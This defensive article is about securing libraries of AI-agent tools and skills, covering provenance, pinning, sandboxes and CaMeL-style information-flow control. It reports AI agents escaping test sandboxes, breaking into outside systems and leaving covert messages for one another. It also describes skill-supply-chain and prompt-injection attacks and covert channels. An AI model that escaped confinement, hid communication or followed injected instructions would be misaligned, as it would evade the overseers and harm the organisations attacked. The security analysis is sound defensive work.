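There is much less current evidence on how many faults people catch in AI-written code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes research in which developers trusted generated code too readily, skipped critical review and rated it as more secure than human-written code. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who programmed with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to think it secure. Both findings concern people's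 confidence and don't show how many faults a trained reviewer whose only task was review would find.

The two specialists who hand-labelled a sample of 200 skills for *Agent Skills in the Wild* spent 15 to 30 minutes on each and initially disagreed about 34. Most of these disagreements were about code that could have been either a legitimate function or an attack. An expert who reads every line may therefore still not know what the author intended.

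Patient attackers can also get past human reviewers. In 2024, a backdoor in xz Utils, a widely used compression tool, reached early versions of major Linux distributions. The attacker had spent years making honest contributions to the project. *CyberDual* recounts that an engineer found the backdoor by chance while looking into slow logins.

One person would need between 235 and 470 working years to read the 1.88 million distinct skills in the *GitSkills* dataset, at 15 to 30 minutes each. At the same rate, a company could read its own library of 300 tools in 75 to 150 hours. But if its agents added 50 tools a day, reading the new ones would take 12 to 25 hours a day, which is full-time work for two to three people. The company would have to limit how many tools its agents may save, or have people read only the tools that can do serious damage, such as those that make payments.

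A passing test can't replace this reading. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* also cites a benchmark in which attackers could exploit roughly half of the model-written web backends that worked correctly. Ordinary tests check whether a tool does its job, but an attack often uses something else the tool will do. Tests can, however, catch errors that reading misses, such as a wrong total from code that looks reasonable.

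### Tools that pass alone and fail together

All these checks normally examine one tool at a time. In September, Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) assembled 213 cases in *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* in which skills that each passed a security check did harm when an agent used them together. Approving every tool in a library therefore doesn't establish that the library is safe.

Combinations of tools can also fail without an attacker. Suppose one tool reads invoices and returns amounts in cents, and the converter expects whole euros. Both work as described, but every total is a hundred times too large. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) notes that software engineers have studied such mismatches since the 1990s and developed ways to test combinations of settings as well as single parts.

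Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, estimated how common risky combinations of skills are on ClawHub. They listed what each of 1,520 skills can do, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and defined ten forbidden combinations of these abilities. A skill that can read files and a skill that can send data are each acceptable by this standard, but an agent with both can send files to a stranger. On their own, 651 of the skills contained no forbidden combination. Those skills form 211,575 pairs, and software flagged 22.25% of them.

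The researchers checked 200 of the warnings by hand and estimated that about 18% were real risks (95% interval 11% to 27%), so most of the warnings were wrong. Under an assumption about how risks overlap within a pair, about 4% of all pairs, or some 8,600, would contain a real risk. Even those pairs only make harm possible. When the researchers asked models outright to carry out a harmful action, the models complied most often with no skills installed, so the decisive factor in that test was whether the model would refuse.

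Combining skills can matter more when nobody asks for anything harmful. In one set of tests in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026), agents caused harm in at most 1.4% of runs with a single skill and in about a third of runs with two. With two skills, DeepSeek-V4 caused harm in more than 90% of runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were among the more resistant models.

The same 651 skills also form nearly 46 million groups of three, too many for anyone to read. A company can instead combine the abilities of all the tools installed on one agent and compare the result with its list of forbidden combinations, which takes a computer less than a millisecond. If the check finds a forbidden combination, the simplest remedy is to split the tools between different agents. The check would not catch the mismatch between cents and euros, because neither of those two tools has a dangerous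 ability. The company would find that mismatch by running the two tools together on an invoice with a known total.

### Which faults review catches

Review works best on code that is unrelated to the tool's purpose. If a routine sends invoices to a stranger, a scanner can search for the network call and a reader can question it. The backdoor that lowers one supplier's invoices may be just as easy to spot, because a currency converter doesn't need to check who sent the invoice. Ordinary tests would probably miss it, so reading the code is the better defence if the tool is short and does only one job. The same check would be much harder to find in a thousand lines of general bookkeeping code.

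Missing code is harder to notice than suspicious code. If the archive tool in Shao and colleagues' study doesn't check where a file will go, every line in it may still be fine. Models find many such gaps when asked about security, so it is worth asking one every time, preferably from a different company than the model that wrote the tool.

Any scanner that looks for malicious code will miss the yen bug, because dividing by 100 is ordinary arithmetic. A reviewer who knows that yen amounts shouldn't be divided by 100 might catch it, but running a test invoice is more reliable. A covert channel in the extra decimal places is even harder for a reader to spot, because the formatting looks like a stylistic choice.

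Some faults aren't in the file when the reviewer reads it. The exchange-rate service may later change its units, or somebody may install a second tool that is incompatible with the first. The skill itself may also change after approval, leaving the company running code that nobody has reviewed.

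## Provenance, signatures and fixed versions in practice

A company can tell whether a tool has changed since its approval by storing the file's hash. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same number, and changing even one character gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given file. If a reviewer approved the currency converter on Monday and its hash is the same on Friday, the file has not changed.

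A digital signature can show who approved the file, which a hash alone can't. The reviewer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An attacker who alters the converter can calculate its new hash but can't produce the reviewer's signature for it.

Attackers sometimes steal private keys, and a stolen key works until its owner notices. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, avoids long-lived keys. A guide to securing agent plugins from Red Hat (2026), the software company where the project began, explains that Sigstore issues short-lived certificates tying each signature to an identity. Sigstore also records every signature in a public log, where people can look for signatures in their name that they never made.

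### What a provenance record holds

An *attestation* is a signed statement about one or more files. In the format defined by the in-toto project, it contains the files' names and hashes, a label for the kind of statement, and the content itself. A *provenance record* is an attestation that describes a *build*, the process that turns source code into the file people install. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, sets out what a provenance record should contain.

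Suppose a programmer wrote the converter. The record might state that a particular build service produced the file at 10:05 on 3 March, from one exact version of the source code and two listed packages. Before installing the file, the company's software would make three checks:

1. The file's hash matches the hash in the record.
2. The signature is valid, and the company accepts that signer for that build service.
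3. The inputs, such as the address of the source code, are the ones the company expects.

The third check takes the most preparation because somebody has to decide in advance what to expect. Without this check, a valid record for a stranger's converter would pass. SignPath, a code-signing company, points out that SLSA records don't explicitly name a publisher, so customers of commercial software also need the publisher's own signature.

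These checks can stop real attacks. Attackers released malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript package with about 100 million downloads a week, outside the project's normal workflow, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec. A company that accepted only releases with a record from that workflow would probably have rejected them.

### A record for a tool that a model wrote

SLSA has no dedicated field for a model, a prompt or an approver, but most of what a company would want to know about a model-written tool fits somewhere in its provenance record.

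| Information | Place in a SLSA record | Limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool itself | Subject (name and hash) | A skill needs a hash for every file in its folder |
| Author model and version | Parameters | The company can't hash a model that runs on the provider's computers |
| Prompt | External parameters | Prompts may contain confidential data |
| Tools and web pages the model read | Resolved dependencies | SLSA asks only for a best effort at completeness |
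| Test results | Byproducts, such as logs | The log doesn't show whether the tests were any good |
| Approver | An added field or a separate statement | Other companies' software may ignore it |

SLSA allows added fields and gives the example of one that states whether somebody reviewed the code. Software ignores added fields it doesn't recognise, so SLSA advises that ignoring a field should never turn a refusal into an approval. A field meaning "approved by the finance team" follows this advice, because software that requires approval and can't find it will refuse the tool. A field meaning "written by a faulty model version" does not follow it, because software that ignores the field will run the tool. A company should therefore keep a separate list of recalled tools and check it every time it runs a tool.

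SLSA assumes that the build service accurately records what it did. The model that writes a tool shouldn't keep this record, because it could copy code from a planted tool and leave that tool off the list, on purpose or by mistake. The software that runs the model is a better choice, since it sends the prompt, selects the model and can log every file the model opens.

SLSA's third build level requires a complete list of external parameters, so that outsiders have no other way to influence the build. An agent that browses the web while writing a tool could hardly meet this requirement, because any page it reads might affect the code, but one that works from a fixed set of files has a better chance.

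Existing registries support only part of this. PyPI and npm, its JavaScript counterpart, accept provenance backed by Sigstore. But Red Hat found neither code signing nor central vetting in the marketplace for Claude Code plugins, which bundle skills with commands and scripts. The header of a SKILL.md file has no dedicated fields for the model that wrote the skill, the prompt or the approver. A developer can add these as free text, but the text alone proves nothing because whoever wrote the skill could have put anything there. GitHub's co-author credits, which the *GitSkills* dataset uses to identify AI assistants, are also voluntary.

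### Genuine records for bad code

Provenance shows where code came from, not whether it works or is safe. A trusted maintainer put the backdoor in XZ Utils, and a valid signature on the release would have shown only who released it.

A build record might still have made the attack harder. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) cites xz Utils as a case where the released package maliciously differed from the source code. If Linux distributions had accepted only packages built from the public source by an independent service, that difference could not have reached users. But the maintainer could have put the whole backdoor in the source code instead, and the build record would still have been accurate.

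Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a more recent case, in which a Python package impersonated a popular AI tool. The package's public source code was a decoy. An automated workflow published the package to PyPI using a short-lived login, as security guides recommend, but the file it published was one the attacker had uploaded by hand. The login correctly identified the workflow but didn't show what was in the file. Others reported the package within an hour because of its behavior rather than its origin.

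When a model writes the tools, knowing the author is even less useful for judging the quality of a particular file. GPT-4.1 wrote both sound and unsafe tools in Shao and colleagues' experiment, and a signature naming the model as author would be equally valid for all of them. It would also be valid if a poisoned web page had misled the model while it was writing.

SLSA provenance is meant to let people check that a build met expectations and to let others rebuild the file. If a second build service produces a file with the same hash, an attacker would have had to compromise both services to change it. But a model given the same prompt again will usually write different code, which is also why diverse double-compiling doesn't work on models. A company can partly solve this by keeping separate records of the writing and the building. Nobody can repeat the writing exactly, so its record is only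 a log. But if the build is deterministic, anyone can repeat it and check that the installed file came from the code the model wrote.

Copied code is harder to trace. A list of dependencies identifies the files the model read, but not the lines it copied from them. A payroll tool with ten lines copied from a planted tool still has its own hash and a genuine record naming the company's own agent as author. Code that a model reproduces from its training data doesn't appear in the list, because the model didn't open a file to get it.

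### Skills that changed after approval

In June 2026, the security firm AIR showed how a skill can become harmful without any change to its files. AIR published a skill advertised as a way to build web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool. The skill contained no malicious code, but it included instructions for agents to follow the installation steps on a web page that AIR controlled. The page was harmless when scanners examined the skill. After people installed the skill, AIR changed the page to instruct agents to download and run a script.

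The script collected only the user's email address. AIR said that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, and that every scanner it tried had marked the skill safe. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* cautions that the 26,000 figure comes from AIR alone and that the firm was launching its own managed marketplace. The method is better documented. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) followed the traces on GitHub, including the request to add the skill to a popular collection, and found the skill file still public in September.

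A hash or signature would not have caught the change, because the skill's own files stayed the same. To prevent such changes, the company has to control whatever the skill refers to. It could copy the installation instructions into the package and hash them with everything else, or refuse skills that tell agents to follow outside pages. These measures would also help when nobody planned an attack. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that web addresses many authors had used as examples were sending some visitors to scam sites.

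In the campaign that Zenity Labs uncovered in August 2026, the attacker changed the skills themselves. The attacker had copied the source code and skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a similar name. The copied skills were on the public registry skills.sh by 5 July, still clean. On 11 July, the attacker added instructions that led agents to run a program that steals passwords and keys. The skills stayed on the registry until 2 August, when GitHub and Vercel, which operates the registry, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

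By then, the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs for this family of skills. This count combines installs of several related skills, can include many by the same user, and includes some from before 11 July, so it doesn't measure the number of victims. Zenity doesn't know how many separate users were affected. Researchers spotted the attacker's two Python packages on PyPI within two hours, but the malicious skills remained available for about three weeks.

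*Version pinning*, which means fixing a dependency to one exact reviewed version, would have helped some of these users. A company that reviewed the skills on 5 July and pinned that version would have kept the clean files. But a company that first reviewed them on 12 July would have pinned the malicious version unless the reviewer noticed the problem.

Pinning also protects against a bad update from a publisher that was honest when the company chose it. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) reports that in September 2026, attackers used compromised MemTensor packages on npm and PyPI to distribute a program that steals login details. Software that always installs the latest version can pick up such a release automatically. A Molecule AI security notice quotes guidance from OWASP, a software-security organisation, that advises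 companies to pin component versions and require signatures on plugins.

### Plugin4Shell

Pinning works only if the software checks what it has received. A plugin marketplace can pin each plugin to a *commit*, an exact snapshot of its code that Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, identifies by a hash. In September 2026, AIR reported in *Plugin4Shell* that four widely used coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) asked for the pinned commit but never confirmed that they had received it. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version.

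According to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026), Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so even a harmless plugin installed months earlier could be replaced without the user doing anything. Reviewing the plugin didn't help, because the agent installed different code from what had been reviewed.

Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the remedy as a single line of code that checks which commit is present after the download and stops if it isn't the pinned one. The check has to be in the agent because the agent does the downloading. A marketplace can block some versions of the attack by restricting where plugins may come from, but AIR says it can't block them all.

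Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' public pages in late September.

| Agent | Fix | What the company's public pages showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released 16 June | Release notes that didn't mention the fix |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | A changelog entry about verifying plugin commits |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No changelog entry about such a check |
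| Gemini CLI | None planned | A move to a successor product for consumer users |

Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the four companies, and no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. AIR says it told all four in June, that Anthropic confirmed its fix that month, and that Google said in August it would not patch Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. AIR has an interest in making the flaw sound serious, since it sells a marketplace that it says was unaffected. But the entry in OpenAI's changelog is independent evidence that the check was missing.

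The missing advisories are a problem for companies that update only when a vendor announces a security fix. Such a company could have read every release note for Claude Code and still not known that it needed version 2.1.179. GitHub's documentation described pinned plugins as immune to the kind of change that AIR had demonstrated. Specialists also had an incomplete understanding of pinning. Red Hat's August guide says that Claude Code plugins had no version pinning, whereas AIR and Digital Matters describe a marketplace catalogue that can pin them. The accounts may differ because pinning is optional.

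A company can avoid the flaw in its own library by hashing each tool immediately before every run and comparing the result with the approved hash, as Bai and colleagues' software did with its robot skills. This would work however the file reached the computer, but it wouldn't cover a web page or online service that the tool contacts during the run.

### Tracing, recall and rollback

Provenance can't show that a tool is sound, but it is very useful once someone discovers a fault. Some SLSA fields, such as the build service's settings and references to its logs, are meant mainly for investigating incidents. Each record can also include an identifier for the run that produced the file. An investigator could use that identifier to trace a faulty converter to the conversation in which a model wrote it, including the prompt, the examples the model had read and the tests it ran.

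The records can also be searched in the other direction. Suppose a company has 300 tools and learns that one version of its author model often omits input checks. The company finds in its records that this version wrote 60 of the tools. Another 20 tools call one of those 60, and a model wrote 35 more after reading one of the 60. The company can withdraw the 60 at once, suspend the 20 that depend on them, and review all 115. At 15 to 30 minutes per tool, the review would take 29 to 58 hours. Without records, the company would have to review all 300 tools, which would take 75 to 150 hours, and to be safe it would have to suspend them all in the meantime.

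This kind of recall has no close equivalent for code written by human programmers. A company that finds one careless mistake by an employee wouldn't normally withdraw everything that employee ever wrote. But a model version can repeat the same mistake in hundreds of tools, and withdrawing them all takes little work if another model can rewrite them. The record must name the exact version, because an entry that lists only "Claude" or "GPT" would force the company to recall far too much.

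A recall works best if agents fetch tools from a central library or check the list of recalled tools before each run. The converter then stops everywhere as soon as the company adds it to the list. Public marketplaces have much less control over installed copies. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* points out that users still had to delete these by hand after Vercel and GitHub removed the skills that Zenity had reported. Even a fast removal can be too late. According to Trent, PyPI took about an hour to remove the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded, and by then fifteen systems had run it.

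*Rollback* means returning to an earlier approved version, which is easy if the library keeps every version under its own hash and never overwrites a file. If the company discovers that Tuesday's update introduced the yen bug, it can restore Monday's converter in seconds and repair the new one later. But the old version may be out of date if, for example, an exchange-rate service has changed its units, and other tools may depend on the newer version's output. The company should therefore test the old converter on a few invoices with known totals before using it again.

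Restoring the tool doesn't correct the invoices it has already processed. The company also needs a log of which version handled each invoice. This log is separate from the record of how the tool was written. If it shows that the faulty converter ran from Tuesday to Friday, the company can convert that week's yen invoices again and correct the accounts. If the tool sent invoices to a stranger, a rollback can't get them back, but the company can use the log to find out which customers to warn.

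## Sandboxes and limited permissions in practice

A sandbox can protect a company even when nobody has found the fault in a tool. Suppose a reviewer missed a few lines in a currency converter that collect saved passwords and send them to a stranger. If the converter can't open the password file or connect to the internet, those lines fail.

### What each layer restricts

An operating system runs each program as a separate *process*, which normally can't read another program's memory. But a process usually has the same access to files and the network as the user who started it. If the bookkeeping agent runs under an accountant's login, the converter can open every file that the accountant can.

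*File permissions* are the simplest remedy. The company can run the converter under its own account, which has permission to read the table of exchange rates but not the accountant's files. A *container* goes further by restricting the converter to a small set of files and hiding all other running programs from it.

All containers on a computer share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles requests such as opening a file. A flaw in the kernel can let code escape its container. Google's gVisor reduces this risk by placing another program in front of the kernel to handle most requests. A small virtual machine, or micro-VM, gives the tool its own kernel on simulated hardware, so code that takes over that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine. A micro-VM uses more memory and takes longer to start than a container, which matters for a converter that finishes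 in milliseconds.

*WebAssembly* may suit such a small tool better. It is a format for compiled programs that run inside another program, called a runtime. A WebAssembly program starts with no access to files or the network, and can use only its own memory and the functions the runtime gives it. The company's software could look up the exchange rate and pass it in with the amount, and the converter would return one number. However, a tool written in Python needs a Python interpreter that runs inside WebAssembly, and some Python packages don't work there.

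With any of these layers, the company can also block all network connections or allow only listed addresses. A converter that fetches its own rates needs only one address, but a tool that can contact an address can usually also send data to it. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that gVisor and micro-VMs don't prevent a tool from misusing functions it is permitted to use. A tool that is allowed to send email, for example, can send confidential data to a stranger.

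None of these layers checks whether the answer is right. If the converter has the yen bug, the executor still writes the wrong amount to the ledger, because it has permission to write there.

### Permissions for tools and skills

*Least privilege* means giving each program only the access its job requires. The currency converter needs exchange rates, the tool that reads invoices needs the inbox, and the payment tool needs the bank account. If all three run with the agent's combined permissions, malicious code in the converter could make payments. Running each tool with only its own permissions limits that code to the exchange rates.

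Skills are harder to limit in this way. The survey by Jiang and colleagues lists per-tool permissions for governing tools, but sandboxing, provenance and trust levels for governing skills. A tool call has a fixed form, whereas a skill may run several scripts and call several tools in an order the agent chooses.

Skills often get more access than they need. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a user approves a skill once and the skill then keeps permission to read and write files, download code and open network connections. In December 2025, security researchers demonstrated the danger by running real ransomware through an approved skill.

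The Agent Skills format lets authors declare what a skill needs, but the declaration is optional and not binding. A company that puts a skill in a sandbox therefore can't easily tell whether the limits are right. ChatGPT plugins, an earlier way to extend a model, were stricter. Each plugin could perform only the operations in its published list, and it ran on its provider's servers, not on the user's computer. But writing a plugin required programming, and plugins couldn't describe long procedures. Few people used them, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024.

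A skill's access also depends on the product that runs it. Li and colleagues note that the same SKILL.md file runs in a sandbox on the Claude API, Anthropic's service for developers, but with the user's full permissions in Claude Code. Anthropic has since added optional file and network isolation to Claude Code.

A company can set stricter rules for its own library by requiring every tool to list the files and network addresses it needs, and having the sandbox block everything else. The author model can draft the list, but a reviewer should compare it with the tool's purpose, because a model that hid a password thief in the converter would also request network access. For skills, the limits must apply to the agent as well as the scripts, or the agent could follow the skill's written instructions and do what the sandbox stops the scripts from doing.

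### Tracking where data came from

Fixed permissions can't distinguish a payment the user requested from one requested in a malicious email, because both use the same tool. *Information-flow control* also considers where the data came from. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), its aim is to keep untrusted data from influencing sensitive actions without authorisation.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) uses two models and a special interpreter. If a user asks the agent to pay today's invoices, the first model sees the request and the tool descriptions, but not the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has the second model extract the amounts, converts them and pays. The second model reads the emails but can't call any tools.

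The interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it can check the call against a policy, such as "pay only accounts on the supplier list". If an email contains an instruction to send out the customer list, the instruction may affect the second model's output, but the program has no step that sends the list.

This protection makes agents less useful. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested five models on 112 tasks that required several agents to work together. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. CaMeL's first model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers had to add exact output formats to the tool descriptions. A library that already records these formats would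 be easier to use with CaMeL.

The 21.6-point loss comes from separating the models, because Peters-Gill and colleagues used no policies. Policies can cause a much larger loss. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), four models each attempted 21 tasks in a simulated Slack workspace. They completed 61 of the 84 attempts with CaMeL but no policies, and 20 with CaMeL and policies. Separating the models therefore accounts for at most 23 failed attempts, while adding policies reduced completions by another 41.

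Tallam and Miller cite an early completion rate of 67% for CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 office tasks with simulated attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%). The researchers had adapted CaMeL's published code to their own set-up, which may have lowered its score. Two less strict designs, SecureClaw and Progent, each completed 59 tasks but let some attacks through.

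CaMeL also leaves several gaps that matter for a tool library:

- It treats tool descriptions as trusted, so it wouldn't protect against a planted tool with a malicious description.
- Its protection doesn't automatically extend to groups of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that one agent can pass untrusted text to another, which then treats the text as an instruction from its user. Keeping instructions and data separate between agents stopped every attack in their tests, at an average cost of another 3.2 points.
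- A false value can still affect what the program does. Suppose the program asks a person to approve every invoice above 1,000 euros. The yen bug makes a 9,000-euro invoice look like 90 euros, so the program skips the approval.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with false values in agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their version of CaMeL retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The planning model had to write instructions for every situation in advance because it never saw the screen.

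All of these designs need to know where a value came from, which is hard to track once a model has read it. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that CaMeL's labels disappear when a value enters a model's conversation. FIDES, a design from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested how well FIDES traced the influence of data in 400 scenarios created for the paper. FIDES scored 0.522 on a scale where 1 means no missed connections and no false alarms, while the paper's own method scored 0.928. However, that method examines a run afterwards, so it could help an investigator but couldn't stop a payment.

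A less resource-intensive approach is to check each tool call just before it runs. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why reviewing a skill beforehand can't always replace this check. Suppose two email skills have identical code, but the instructions in one have the agent fill in a fixed template, while those in the other have it include a password. If the review can't distinguish them, it can't safely exempt either from later checks. A check just before the call can use the actual message, the recipient and the user's request.

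On eight benchmarks, PACE reduced task completion by at most three points. It had the lowest or joint-lowest attack success rate in 76 of 79 comparisons. However, the tested version can restore some calls that one of its checks has blocked, so it lacks the full guarantee that the researchers proved for a stricter version. In a small test with attacks that adapted to the defence, none of 30 attempts succeeded, but that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 12%.

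### When test environments failed to contain agents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had reached outside systems from test environments that should have had no internet access. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access in its incident that month.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. During security tests, the sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through OpenAI's internal package service, which could reach the internet. Agents used previously unknown flaws in that service to get out, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

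The package service also gave the agents a covert channel. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but they left messages for one another in the service and shared what they had found. As Lampson warned, confinement must cover every other program that the confined program can use.

OpenAI had not applied its monitoring of models' reasoning to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. One internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant these findings were. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate case in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub.

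Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude entered the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. Claude didn't need to break out of the test environment because its internet connection had been left open, which the report attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that ran some of the tests. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The review missed a January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, so the true count is higher than six.

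The European Commission asked both companies for information in October. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission, in its first requests to leading AI developers, asked whether their models run in environments they can't break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the EU's AI Act, which exempts research, covers models that escape from tests.

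Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

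A stored converter is much easier to contain than these agents were, because a fixed program can't invent a new way out when the first one fails. The agents were also highly capable models with reduced safeguards, working on tasks that required them to break into software. OpenAI later found that the software and system prompt of its public product could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in such tests.

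A tool that downloads packages every time it starts needs a connection to a package service, which was the weak point in the OpenAI incident. The company can avoid this by installing the packages when it builds the tool, then running the tool without a connection. Before relying on a sandbox, it should also try to reach the internet from inside, because Anthropic and Irregular hadn't realised that their connection was open.

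### Useful tools need access

The converter is easy to confine because it needs little access. A tool that reads invoices, pays them and updates the ledger would save far more work, but it needs access to the inbox, the bank account and the ledger. Strict rules about untrusted data also hinder it, since the amount and account number on every invoice come from an outsider. Tallam and Miller blame many of CaMeL's failures on a policy that treats all untrusted data as equally risky.

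Tallam and Miller propose matching the checks to the possible harm. An agent could read low-risk data freely, but would need a quick confirmation before using untrusted data to change the user's own files. Irreversible actions, such as bank transfers, would need full checks and stronger approval. They haven't tested this with CaMeL, but they give a good reason not to ask for confirmation every time, which is that people start approving requests without reading them.

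The company can also limit how much a tool may do. PACE allows permissions with a budget and an expiry date. If the payment tool can pay only known suppliers, up to 5,000 euros a day, a backdoor that goes unnoticed for 20 working days can misdirect at most 100,000 euros. The limit must be high enough for ordinary business, so a company with large invoices has to accept a larger possible loss or have a person approve the largest payments.

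Splitting the tool is another option. One part can read the inbox but has no access to the bank, and the other can make payments but receives only a supplier's number and an amount, not the emails. This takes more work to build, and the first part can still pass on an incorrect amount.

### Which faults a sandbox contains

A sandbox protects against harm that requires access the tool doesn't have, but not against harm from the tool's normal output. The same kind of fault can cause either kind of harm, as the table shows.

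| Fault | Effect of a sandbox | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage | Limits it by blocking theft or deletion outside the tool's permissions | One supplier's invoices still come out low |
| Planted code | Stops it from sending invoices to a stranger if the tool has no network access | Planted code can still change the results |
| Latent bug | Leaves wrong results untouched, but can stop a tool from writing files in the wrong place | 5,000 yen still becomes 50 |
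| Covert channel | Limits it by closing off files and network connections | The tool can hide information in extra decimals or its running time |

A sandbox can limit the damage from some latent bugs. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, for example, file permissions could have prevented the archive tool from writing outside the chosen folder.

The remaining covert channels need separate measures. Tallam and Miller point out that a program can reveal information through its running time, the number of times it repeats a request, or whether it produces an error. They suggest making every run take the same time, capping repetitions and returning errors in the same form as results. A fixed running time of a tenth of a second would hardly matter for the converter, but a tool whose running time varies from one second to an hour would have to take an hour on every run.

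Wrong amounts need a check between the converter and the ledger, such as withholding any amount that doesn't match the bank's record.
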